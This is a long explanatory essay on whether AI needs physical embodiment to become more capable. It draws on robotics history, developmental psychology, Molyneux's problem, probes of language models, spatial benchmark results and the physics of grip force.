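# Embodied AI and robotics as a route to more capable AI

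## What does it mean to say that AI needs the physical world?

Embodied AI, which many companies call physical AI, is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a car. Engineers build it mainly to do physical work. But some researchers, companies and governments think that AI which learns only from text, images and software tasks lacks a sense of space, force and the consequences of actions, and that it would gain this sense by acting in the physical world. If they are right, robotics is a route to more capable AI in general, as well as to better robots.

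Folding a cardboard box illustrates the dispute. A language model, which learns from text and answers in text, can give correct instructions: open the flat sheet into a tube, turn in the short flaps, then the long ones, then push the tabs into their slots. A robot doing the job has to find the edge of the sheet, press hard enough to bend the crease without crushing the wall, and react when a flap springs back. Robots can now do this. The robotics company Generalist reported in April 2026 that, by its own measurements, its robots fold boxes in about 12 seconds each, with a 99% success rate. It is much less clear what such a robot has learned that the language model has not, and whether any of it is useful for other tasks.

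### The basic terms

Writers disagree about how much the word "embodied" covers. *China's Embodied AI*, a 2025 study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, notes that Chinese usage includes simulated bodies as well as physical ones. *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) applies the word to anything that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and learns from the result, including a router that manages traffic on a telecommunications network. Under that definition, saying that AI needs a body means little more than that AI needs to interact with something. The claim is worth testing in the narrower sense, where "embodied" means a machine acting in the physical world.

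Most of these writers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind as the goal, a hypothetical AI with the same cognitive abilities as a human. They hope to add physical feedback, meaning what a system learns from the measured result of an action in the real world, such as whether a flap stayed down. Some of that feedback comes through haptic sensing, which detects pressure, slip, texture and force through contact, along with the position of the limb. They hope physical feedback will improve spatial reasoning, among other abilities. Spatial reasoning means working out positions, distances, shapes, movements and viewpoints.

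Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA extends a vision-language model, which learns from images and text and answers in text, so that it also outputs robot movements. Training usually starts with broad pretraining on a large dataset, followed by narrower post-training for a particular task or behaviour.

To teach a robot to fold the box, a person might control it remotely (teleoperation) and record some successful folds. Training a model to reproduce those recordings is called imitation learning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot makes its own attempts, and training makes the actions that led to better outcomes more likely. Some systems also have a world model, which predicts what will happen next from the current state and an action, so the robot can compare two pushes before making either. Developers often have robots practice in simulation because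 it is cheap. Skills learned this way tend to work less well on real cardboard, and this drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. A deployment feedback loop is a cycle in which robots record data while they work, the data improve the model, and the improved model goes back to the robots.

### Three different claims

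People who say that AI needs the physical world may mean any of three things, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The most ambitious claim is that a body is necessary for general intelligence. Paolo and colleagues hold something close to this. They argue that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can achieve true understanding, which includes grasping which truths matter for action. They point out that every known intelligence has a body, and they cite an experiment that Held and Hein published in 1963. A carousel gave two kittens the same visual input, but only the kitten that controlled its movement developed normal vision. The experiment supports the necessity claim less than it appears to, because both kittens had bodies. The passive kitten lacked control over what it saw, and a program can have that kind of control inside a computer.

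A single system with no body and no robot data would refute the necessity claim if it matched people across the whole range of intellectual work, including questions about space and physical cause. Supporting the claim is harder. A weakness would have to persist through several generations of larger models and then disappear once a model had physical experience. Persistence alone would be weak evidence, since the models might lack something other than a body. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, whom Hannas and colleagues quote, write that embodiment is either an essential pathway to AGI or perhaps part of what the term means. If it is part of the meaning, no evidence could refute the claim, because a disembodied system would not count as AGI whatever it could do.

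A more moderate claim is that general AI could do without physical feedback but would be more capable with it. To test this, researchers could train two models that differ only in that one also learns from robots, then compare them on tasks that involve no robot. If the model that learned from robots did better, that would show transfer and support the claim. The claim would be weakened if that model did no better, or if spending the same money on video, simulation or software tasks produced a larger gain. Physical feedback could also help some abilities more than others.

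The most modest claim is that AI needs physical data only for physical work. If so, a robot that practises on boxes gets better at handling boxes, and perhaps bags and shirts, but its answers on law or algebra do not change. If physical practice also improved performance on non-physical tasks, this claim would understate the value of physical data. The claim would be too strong if a robot worked well after learning only from simulation and ordinary video, because even physical work would then not require physical data.

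### Moravec, Brooks and Cog

The idea that bodies matter for AI has a long history, and much of it starts with what is now called Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives an example. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph, yet computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s and matched people on the cats only in the 2010s. Moravec explained the paradox by arguing that natural selection has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent and only looks hard because people have not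 yet mastered it.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, argues that we shouldn't rely much on the paradox because nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers mostly discuss the ones that interest them. They pass over the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Leaving out these tasks almost automatically makes human and machine difficulty appear inversely related.

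Narayanan also recalls that computer vision was a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox until deep learning produced a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that jump already existed when Moravec published, but researchers had lacked the use of graphics processors. The episode also matters for embodiment, because the networks learned to recognise objects from photographs, without moving or touching anything. Moravec was in any case writing about which abilities are hard to build, and robotics could be very hard without contributing anything to the rest of AI.

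Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, extended the argument from what is difficult to how intelligence should be built. The usual design at the time gave a machine an explicit internal description of the world and its goals, then had it search that description for a plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots that had no central model, coupled sensing closely to action, and operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. The phrase "without representation" overstated his position. Critics often thought he rejected representation altogether, as Brooks remarked in a passage reproduced in a later historical study also titled *Intelligence without Representation*. His group's robots did accumulate internal states, but in the group's view those states had no meaning apart from the robot's interactions with its surroundings.

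From 1993, Brooks and his colleagues applied this thinking to a humanoid robot called Cog. They hypothesized that human-like intelligence requires human-like interaction with the world, including the kind of long contact with people that an infant has. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) describes a machine that approximated a person from the waist up, with 21 independently movable joints, cameras, hearing, a sense of balance and a sense of where its limbs were.

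The Cog team also argued that a body reduces the computation that thinking requires. Someone putting a jug of milk in the refrigerator lets the arm swing like a pendulum and corrects the swing instead of planning the whole motion. People copying a pattern of blocks look at the scene again instead of remembering it, so they notice only drastic changes that an experimenter makes while they look away. Similarly, the team held that a real robot takes less computation than a simulated one, because gravity and friction don't have to be computed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, disagreed and said they should have built Cog as a software simulation.

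Cog learned to point at things it saw by reusing what it had already learned about moving its eyes. The group's robot heads could find a face, locate the eyes in it, and copy a nod or a shake. These results influenced later work on robots that interact with people, but they are a long way from human-level intelligence, and all development had stopped by 2003. The best-known attempt to act on the necessity claim therefore left no positive evidence for it. The outcome does not refute the claim either, because a single robot with the learning methods of the 1990s could gather only a small fraction of an infant's experience, and its builders had nothing like a modern pretrained model to start from.

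### The present case for embodiment

Today's advocates mostly start from what language models lack. Hannas and colleagues set out the reasoning, which they find most developed in China. A language model learns from people's descriptions of the world, which are imperfect. Max Riesenhuber, who co-directs Georgetown's Center for Neuroengineering, told them that the words in such a model have no grounding in experience, so the model has to infer their meanings from how they relate to one another. He sees this as a source of misinterpretation and "hallucination", the production of plausible falsehoods.

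From this diagnosis the CSET study derives five advantages of embodied AI, all of which it labels theoretical:

1. Sensory input and real constraints should make embodied systems less prone to hallucinate.
2. Learning among people should help them acquire emotional, motivational and social intelligence.
3. Only the size, complexity and variety of their surroundings limit the data open to them.
4. The more they learn, the better they manipulate those surroundings, which gives them more to learn from.
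5. Networked machines can each sample different data and share the results in real time, which would shorten the path to AGI.

These points differ in strength. Software can share what one copy has learned with all the others just as robots can, and chat assistants meet far more people than robots do. The argument about data is right about how much the world contains but overlooks that a robot can gather experience no faster than it can move. The prediction about hallucination is the easiest to check, for instance by asking a model the same factual questions before and after robot training, but Hannas and colleagues report no such measurement.

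The Chinese scientists in the study agree that embodiment is important but differ over how important. Four of them lean towards treating it as necessary. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls it "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University describe large models' lack of physical interaction as a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argues that human intelligence depends on learning and deciding through contact with the physical environment as well as on thinking. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, makes a weaker claim, that embodied models are one of three paths to AGI, alongside large information models and brain emulation. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo expects the language model to serve as the robot's brain,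 which would combine the two approaches.

Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, has given perhaps the clearest account of how the parts would fit together, which Qian quotes in translation in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Developers would first build a "brain" with language, image understanding and some ability to judge the physical world. They would then give it hands and feet, so that it could use a world model to predict what will happen and act on the prediction. The results would come back as a reinforcement signal for the model to learn from. For the box, the model would predict that a push will seat the flap, push, detect that the flap sprang back, and adjust itself to make its next prediction and push better.

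Zhang gave the interview shortly before Z.ai's stock-market listing, so he had a commercial reason to describe an ambitious future. But Qian finds the same components in statements by many other Chinese founders and academics, and doubts that marketing explains all of it. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, gives the reason for wanting the loop, which is that a fixed dataset, however large, contains only what people have already expressed. Chinese views vary, however. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in embodiment, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao regards large models as the foundation for everything that comes later, including embodied AI.

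Companies outside China also make this argument. Generalist writes that chatbots lack the intuition that comes from acting in the real world, and that for machines only physical experience can make the knowledge in Wikipedia "finally make sense". The company presents this as a belief. The results it published alongside it are success rates and speeds for folding, packing and sorting, which don't show whether a robot model understands an encyclopaedia better than a chatbot does.

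### The case for software first

Many AI scientists and most of the large AI companies in the United States and Europe expect language models, including those that also handle images, sound and video, to reach AGI first. According to Qian, the leading American laboratories expect AI to become good enough at programming and research to help build its successor, which would be better at both, so that progress compounds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described such a cycle in January 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as the target for AI that builds its next generation without human help. If this works, robotics becomes one more research problem for very capable systems, which could design the simulators, write the controllers and work out which physical data are worth collecting.

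There is much to support this view. A program that fails its tests does so within seconds and at almost no cost, and developers can run thousands of attempts at once, whereas a robot that tears a box needs a new one before it can try again. The history of computer vision also supports the view, because data and processors produced an ability that had seemed to require a body. Even Zhang Peng's approach fits it, since he builds the AI's brain before adding hands.

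The software-first view is weakest in the step from software to everything else. AI as Normal Technology suggests that the limits of machine reasoning may come from a lack of verifiers. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Much physical work may be closer to the legal case. A research system might be very good at designing robots and still have to wait for physical tests of its designs. Like the embodied view, the software-first view therefore relies on transfer, but in the other direction, from code to the physical world.

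Each side's answer also suits its own resources. Qian observes that Chinese companies are short of computing power but strong in manufacturing, so they have reason to favour a theory in which robots matter more than chips. American laboratories have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, and favour the reverse. The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. The Chinese company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and Google DeepMind is among the American developers of world models.

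### Experience without a body

Much of the argument for embodiment is an argument for learning from consequences, which doesn't require a body. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar point when Brooks was urging mobile robots as the foundation of AI research. He replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, he argued, and experiments in them take far less money, effort and expertise.

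Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, give the modern version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They share the embodied camp's complaint about human data. They argue that most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system has been used or soon will be, and that imitation cannot lead to discoveries nobody has made. They propose that systems generate their own data by interacting with their environment. Their main example, though, is mathematical. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proving system, which checks whether each step is valid, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned from constant feedback without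 interacting with the physical world. A model can also get such feedback by running its own code and observing the results, or by operating a computer through the screen.

Silver and Sutton distinguish rewards based on human prejudgement from rewards they call grounded, which come from the consequences of what the AI does. If an expert rates a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can never do better than the expert's opinion. The reward is grounded if someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Their other examples of grounded rewards include exam results, resting heart rate, profit, error rates and carbon dioxide levels. Some of these are physical measurements, but almost none requires the AI to have a body. They say even the strength of a new material might come from a simulator.

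Silver and Sutton do give the physical world a role that software cannot fully replace. They write that a system that had learned to reason from the best human thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton conclude that an AI without this contact with the world would only repeat existing knowledge. Their argument supports physical feedback as a source of new science, but it doesn't show that AI needs a robot body, because the feedback can come through instruments such as a telescope that the system operates remotely, a network of environmental sensors, or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

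The paper is a forecast, and its evidence is uneven. It acknowledges that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded at chess, Go and video games but did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems in the real world. AlphaProof did not have to make that transition, because a proof checker gives a definite verdict on every step. Folding a cardboard box has no such checker, so somebody has to decide what counts as a well-folded box, and a camera or touch sensor has to detect it.

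## Can spatial understanding be learned without a body?

A system that judges from a picture whether a box is folded properly has to work out which edges meet, how far a flap sticks up, and what the side hidden from the camera probably looks like. Many advocates of embodiment expect a system that has never moved or handled anything to do this badly. Evidence on this comes from studies of people and animals with limited movement or senses from birth, and from tests of models that learned about space from text and images alone.

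### Growing up without moving

Held and Hein's kitten experiment tested visually guided behaviour, which is narrower than spatial understanding. They kept pairs of kittens in darkness for the first weeks of life, then put each pair on the carousel, inside a lit, striped drum, for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness and pulled the other round in a small gondola. The walking kittens began stretching out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. They also blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a drop covered with glass. The carried kittens did not reliably do any of this, but after two days of running free in a lit room they put out their paws normally.

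Each of those tests measured whether sight could guide a movement. A carried kitten might have seen that the table was close but not known what to do with its paws. The result suggests that a robot trained only on video will need some practice before it can use what it sees to guide its arm. It provides little evidence about how well a model will answer questions about a picture.

Work with children fits the idea that the carried kitten mainly lacked control over what it saw. *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability* (Farran, Critten and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which six-year-olds trained on a search task. Some chose their own route and others did not, and some walked while others rode in a pushchair. Whether the children chose the route mattered more than whether they walked.

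Moving around on their own seems to help infants develop spatial understanding. In a standard test, a baby watches someone hide a toy under cover A several times and then under cover B, and young babies keep searching under A. The review *The role of locomotion in psychological development* reports a study of babies who were all eight and a half months old. Of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or moving in a baby-walker, 76% searched correctly under B after a three-second delay, compared with 13% of those who had never moved around on their own. Age cannot explain the gap, but early crawlers may differ from late ones in other ways.

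However, children who never crawl or walk can reach the same level of spatial understanding. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews three experiments with two- and three-year-olds who had spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that severely weakens the muscles. None had ever crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In one experiment, children searched for a small object hidden under one of several cups on a tray after the experimenter had turned the tray 180 degrees. The 12 children with the disease did as well as healthy children of the same age. In another, children had to follow a hidden object as it moved among three places, and the 14 children with the disease did better than the healthy group. In the third, French-speaking children with the disease understood spatial words as well as other children and used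 them better, especially the words for "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find hard.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around on one's own is neither necessary nor sufficient for spatial skills. They suggest that the children might have compensated in two ways, through close visual attention and through language. A child who cannot fetch a toy has a strong reason to learn to say exactly where it is, and then sees what happens when an adult acts on the words. The groups were small, and the reviewers warn that an atypical brain may develop by a different route from a typical one. The children also had plenty of bodily experience of space, since they could reach for a cup and adults had carried them through rooms all their lives.

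Farran and colleagues found more mixed results in 53 older children with physical disabilities and learning difficulties, 34 of whom used wheelchairs. The children matched rotated pictures of a monkey, programmed a route for a cartoon robot on a tablet, and learned their way through a virtual maze. Their scores were broadly what their general non-verbal ability would predict, except that the wheelchair users did worse than predicted at matching the rotated pictures. Restricted exploration could explain this difference, but so could the early brain damage that causes cerebral palsy. Nearly all the wheelchair users had cerebral palsy, compared with a third of the children who walked.

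A man born without arms provides a cleaner test of one part of the theory. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. Psychologists had taken this delay as a sign that people solve the task by mentally moving their own hand. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports that the man was as fast and accurate as other people and that awkward positions slowed him too, though he had never had a hand or felt a phantom one. He had somehow learned how human hands can move without having any. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without upper limbs recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people, although it also found that simulating the movement helps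 when conditions are poor.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of such studies, explains the reasoning behind them. If people who lack a kind of bodily experience do as well as others on a task, that experience is not necessary for the task. The inference holds for crawling, walking and using one's hands, but not for having a body at all. Everyone in these studies also had a brain that evolved in moving animals. A neural network doesn't start with one, and these studies don't show whether it can make up the difference from images and text.

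### Matching what one sees with what one has felt

In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight as soon as they could see. If not, part of what we know about shape must come from experience of seeing and touching together.

In 2011 researchers reported a direct test with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth and had just had surgery. Within two days of the operation, each patient handled or looked at a simple block from a children's set and then picked it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time using touch alone and 92% using sight alone, but only 58% when they had felt the block and had to find it by sight. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers later retested three of the patients with new shapes. All three had improved sharply, one within five days,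 with no training beyond ordinary life.

In *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, Schwenkler (2012) objected that the test is fair only if the patients saw the blocks well enough to form an adequate idea of their shapes. Someone could match two views of a block by a corner or an edge without seeing it as a solid object. If the patients did this, they failed because of poor sight, and the result doesn't show whether sight and touch share a sense of shape from the start.

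Two later studies leave the question open. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested two boys in Ethiopia who were born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each matched a felt shape to a seen one in 9 trials out of 10. This result is equally consistent with an ability present from the start and with fast learning in the days before the test. The boys could also often pick out the odd figure in a set, such as a triangle among four-sided shapes, which suggests that some grasp of geometry develops without sight. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of blind people doing such tasks by touch had conflicting results, with one finding them worse than sighted people and another finding them about equal.

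Chicks allow a stricter test, because they hatch with mature senses and a day in the dark does not harm their eyes. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in complete darkness beside wooden cubes that were either smooth or studded with bolts. A day later they put each chick in a lit arena with both kinds of cube behind mesh. Chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth cube, compared with 45% for chicks raised with bumpy ones. The effect is moderate, and smooth and bumpy cubes are easier to tell apart than a cube and a sphere. But the chicks had never seen anything before the test, so they could not have learned the link between touch and sight from experience of both.

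The chick results show that an individual can link sight and touch without learning to from experience, but the chicks inherited that wiring from ancestors that saw and touched, so experience may still have been necessary. The developer of a machine learning model would have to build the link in or supply data from which the model can learn it. The patients' results suggest that a brain with both senses working can learn the link quickly. Neither result shows whether a system with only one of the two senses would have a poorer idea of shape, or what touch might add to it.

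### Maps inside a language model

A model that learns only from text has less to go on than any of these people or animals. Researchers can nevertheless look for spatial information inside it with a linear probe. When a language model reads a place name, each of its layers turns the name into a list of thousands of numbers, which we can call *h*. The probe is a simple formula that tries to compute latitude and longitude from that list:

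(latitude, longitude) = *Wh* + *b*

Here *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a constant offset. Researchers choose the *W* and *b* that minimize the error on places whose coordinates they know, leaving the language model unchanged. They then test the formula on places they did not use to choose *W* and *b*. The formula can only add up weighted numbers, so if it still works, the coordinates must already be present in the model in a form that is easy to extract.

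In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the locations of places from the internal activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. The probes recovered most of the variation in position for places around the world and across the United States, but much less for places within New York City. Results improved with model size, and more complicated probes did hardly better than linear ones. They also found single neurons whose activity tracked a place's coordinates. Accuracy fell when they withheld a whole country or state at a time from the probes' training data instead of scattered places, so part of what the probes learned was specific to the regions in that data.

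This shows that a model can learn some spatial structure from text alone, since Llama 2 arranged cities roughly as they lie. But a probe shows what information a model holds, not whether the model uses it to answer a question. People also write about where cities are all the time, in timetables, border descriptions and news reports, but they rarely describe how a half-folded box looks from behind.

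Whether such a structure amounts to understanding is partly a philosophical question. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that a mind could think without ever having had senses. He asks the reader to imagine a "pure thinker", an idea that builds on the medieval philosopher Avicenna's floating man, who receives no sensation and still knows that he exists. A pure thinker could reason about logic, arithmetic and its own thoughts. If such a being is possible, thought doesn't require senses, and we can't conclude that a language model understands nothing just because it lacks them. Chalmers doesn't claim that this proves language models think, and he allows that some concepts, such as the look of red, may depend on the senses.

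The best reply accepts that a pure thinker is possible but denies that space is like arithmetic. It draws on Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which compares a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. A pure thinker could know the structure of space without knowing what in the world has that structure. For example, it could know all the geometry of left and right but could not work out from the geometry which was which, because the two are mirror images.

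That reply is persuasive about a being cut off from the world. It is less persuasive about a language model, because the model's training text comes from people who were looking at the things they described, and even less so about a model that also learns from photographs. A camera can show which side is left without being attached to a body. So the philosophical dispute is mainly about senses, and the case for a body has to rest on something that images leave out.

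### How models score on spatial tests

Several benchmarks test spatial understanding in models with access to images. VSI-Bench consists of questions about the layout of indoor scenes shown on video. Experts wrote each MMSI-Bench question by hand so that answering it requires combining information from several images. MindCube tests whether a model given a few views of a scene can work out the hidden parts and imagine other viewpoints. SITE draws on more than thirty older datasets, and EmbSpatial covers spatial relations in scenes shown from a first-person view.

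In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on all five using the same procedure. Most of the researchers work at the Chinese company SenseTime, and the last row of the table is their own model. The dates refer to the model versions.

| | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube | SITE | EmbSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
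| People | 79.2 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 90.3 |
| Random guessing | 34.0 | 25.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 53.6 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 57.1 | 78.8 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 47.9 | 37.8 | 63.6 | 47.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 55.0 | 41.8 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 52.5 | 45.2 | 70.9 | 62.3 | 84.3 |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 42.1 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 76.3 |
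| The same model after spatial training (2025) | 68.8 | 43.3 | 85.7 | 47.7 | 72.0 |

The table shows how these general-purpose models performed in 2025, and all of them have since had successors. The gap between them and people depended heavily on the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below people on SITE and 6 below on EmbSpatial, which is about first-person scenes like those a robot would see, but 52 below on MMSI-Bench. The models did worst when they had to combine several views into one scene.

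Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what a robot needs in *Embodied3DBench*. They rendered tabletop scenes in a simulator and generated about 21,000 questions, some with answers in 2D image coordinates and others in 3D, in metres. In one sample question, the model is given the point (673, 363) on the yellow body of a banana and must determine whether that exact point is visible in a second image taken from elsewhere and, if so, at what coordinates. The 13 models they tested date mostly from 2025.

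To answer, a model has to recognise the banana in both pictures, which vision-language models do well. It also has to work out from the other objects how the camera moved, and decide which part of the peel the point was on. If the second camera is behind the banana, the right answer is "not visible", even though the banana itself is in plain sight. If the point is still in view, the model has to give its new position, and its score drops with the distance from the true one. GPT-5 scored 53.9 out of 100 on the 2D version of this task and 29.2 on the 3D version, while people scored 79.2 and 66.1.

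GPT-5 averaged 54.4 in 2D and 47.8 in 3D across all the tasks, while people averaged 74.8 and 61.2. GPT-5 was slightly better than people at spatial relations, such as which object is on the left or how far apart two things are (77.7 against 72.7). It was much worse at predicting the path a robot's gripper should take (38.0 against 68.6 in 3D). Zhang and colleagues found that 36% of its errors came from matching the instruction to the wrong part of an object, 29% from wrong distances or positions in 3D, and 20% from misplaced coordinates in the image.

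The human scores need careful interpretation too. People scored only 46.6 at locating objects in 3D coordinates, yet they pick up mugs without trouble. They don't state a mug's position in metres before reaching for it, and they correct the hand on the way. People hardly ever need to estimate coordinates as numbers, so a model that beats them at it may still be worse at handling a mug.

### What more spatial data achieved

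Cai and colleagues asked how much of the deficit would disappear if models were trained on more suitable examples. They assembled SenseNova-SI-8M, a collection of about 8.5 million questions and answers, roughly half of them new. Existing datasets had plenty of questions about distances and simple relations but few about changes of viewpoint, so the team generated many of those from annotated scans of real rooms, photographs of cluttered tables, and videos of people's activities filmed both from their own viewpoint and from outside. They then trained several existing models on the collection without changing the models' design or having them move a camera or touch anything.

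The last two rows of the table show the effect of the training on InternVL3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. It gained 27 points on VSI-Bench, 15 on MMSI-Bench and 44 on MindCube, overtaking GPT-5 on all three, but lost 4 points on EmbSpatial.

The MindCube result looks better than it is. The training data included questions from MindCube's own training set, which share the test's format though not its items. It is also possible to score well above chance on MindCube without seeing the pictures. When Cai and colleagues removed the images, their SenseNova model still scored 52.5, where guessing gives 33. The images did help SenseNova, raising its score by 33 points, whereas a rival model trained specifically on MindCube scored 50.7 without them and 51.7 with them. SenseNova also did fairly well, scoring 75.6, on a stricter version that required the right answer under every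 ordering of the options. But the handwritten questions of MMSI-Bench are probably the better guide to general ability, and on those it still scored 54 points below people.

Other results suggest that the model learned something more general than question formats. In one experiment, the team trained a model on a single dataset that required it to connect a person's own view of an activity with an outside view of it. The model then improved at finding paths through mazes and at working out the relative positions of cameras, in images that looked quite different. Although no training example contained more than 16 video frames, the main model did just as well on VSI-Bench with 32 or 64 frames, and did worse only at 128.

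The gains shrank as the data grew. Cai and colleagues doubt that more data alone will bring models to human level, and say further progress may need new methods.

### Where the remaining errors come from

A lack of suitable training images explains much of the deficit. GPT-5 was strong on simple spatial relations but weak on changes of viewpoint. Public datasets had few examples of such changes, and training on more of them let a far smaller model outperform GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues got an even larger gain by training Qwen3-VL-4B, which has half as many parameters as InternVL3-8B, on 1.3 million questions from their simulator. Its average score rose from 56.5 to 69.0 in 2D and from 40.1 to 72.5 in 3D, where it exceeded the human average.

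That comparison makes the model look better than it is, because its training questions came from the same simulator as the test. For questions about where to grasp an object, the answer marked correct is the place where the simulated gripper closed. A person who picks a different but equally good spot loses points, while a model trained on many examples of the gripper's grasps can learn which spots it tends to use. Even so, such a large gain is hard to reconcile with the view that a model must act before it can locate things in space.

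Some 3D errors may be impossible to fix through training. A small object close to the camera and a large one far away can produce the same image, and telling them apart depends on information about the lens. A model without that information has to guess the scale from the usual sizes of objects, as does a person looking at the same photograph.

Model design accounts for another part. After identical training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 on MindCube and a 2-billion-parameter version only 41.8, though the two were much closer on VSI-Bench. Cai and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn changes of viewpoint. Reasoning in words also seems to suit spatial problems badly. On questions about relative direction, the team's model scored 40.6 after training on bare answers, but between 17.0 and 31.8 after training on answers with one of three styles of written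 reasoning. The long chains of reasoning tended to contradict themselves. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, extra viewpoints raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.2 to 2.7 points, depending on the task, which is less than one would expect if the model simply needed more pictures of the scene.

The remaining possible explanation is lack of action, and these tests provide no direct evidence for or against it. The trained models were much like the carried kitten, because they learned from recordings in which people or a simulated robot moved the camera and handled the objects. They learned a great deal that way, so acting is not necessary for most of what the benchmarks measure, though it might still be a more efficient way to learn. Researchers could test this by repeating the kitten experiment with software. One copy of a model would choose each new viewpoint in a simulated room, a second copy would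 receive exactly the same images without choosing them, and both would then take the same tests.

In a small trial, spatial training without action made a model better at controlling a simulated robot arm, but it still failed in at least two-thirds of attempts. Cai and colleagues gave the model no training in robot control and tested it on instructions full of words like "left" and "on top of". With the standard prompt, it succeeded in 16.6% of attempts, up from 10.4% before the spatial training. With a prompt that made the objects easier to identify, it succeeded in 33.3%, up from 20.8%. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without the spatial training, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts with the standard prompt and 45.8% with the other.

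## What does touch tell a robot that a camera cannot?

A robot can locate every edge of a cardboard box and still crush it, because a surface's position doesn't determine how hard to press. The robot could measure the force with touch sensors, or use a camera to see what happens to the cardboard and adjust. Engineers can compare the two approaches by running the same robot with and without touch sensors.

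### What the fingers hide

The normal force is the force of a finger pushing straight into a surface. On a rigid object it leaves almost no visible trace, so a light grip on a steel mug looks the same as a hard one. Stiffness is the force needed to make a dent of a given depth, and a camera shows only the dent. The coefficient of friction, which measures how well two surfaces hold each other, changes with dust and moisture that may not be visible. The fingers also block the camera's view of the contact, including the small sliding movements at its edge that start a slip.

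An object slips when the sideways force on a contact exceeds the coefficient of friction multiplied by the normal force. Suppose two fingers hold an object that weighs 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple, and the coefficient is 0.5. Each finger carries half the weight, or 1 newton, so the normal force *N* at each finger has to satisfy

0.5 × *N* ≥ 1, which means *N* ≥ 2 newtons.

To hold an object between two fingers, each finger must press with at least the object's weight divided by twice the coefficient of friction. *Feedback and feedforward processes underlying grip-load force coupling* (Gissot-Augurelle, 2003) gives coefficients of 0.8 for skin on brass and 0.27 when the brass is covered with talc. A 250-gram brass object therefore needs about 1.5 newtons from each finger when clean and 4.5 when powdered, although its shape, size and weight are the same.

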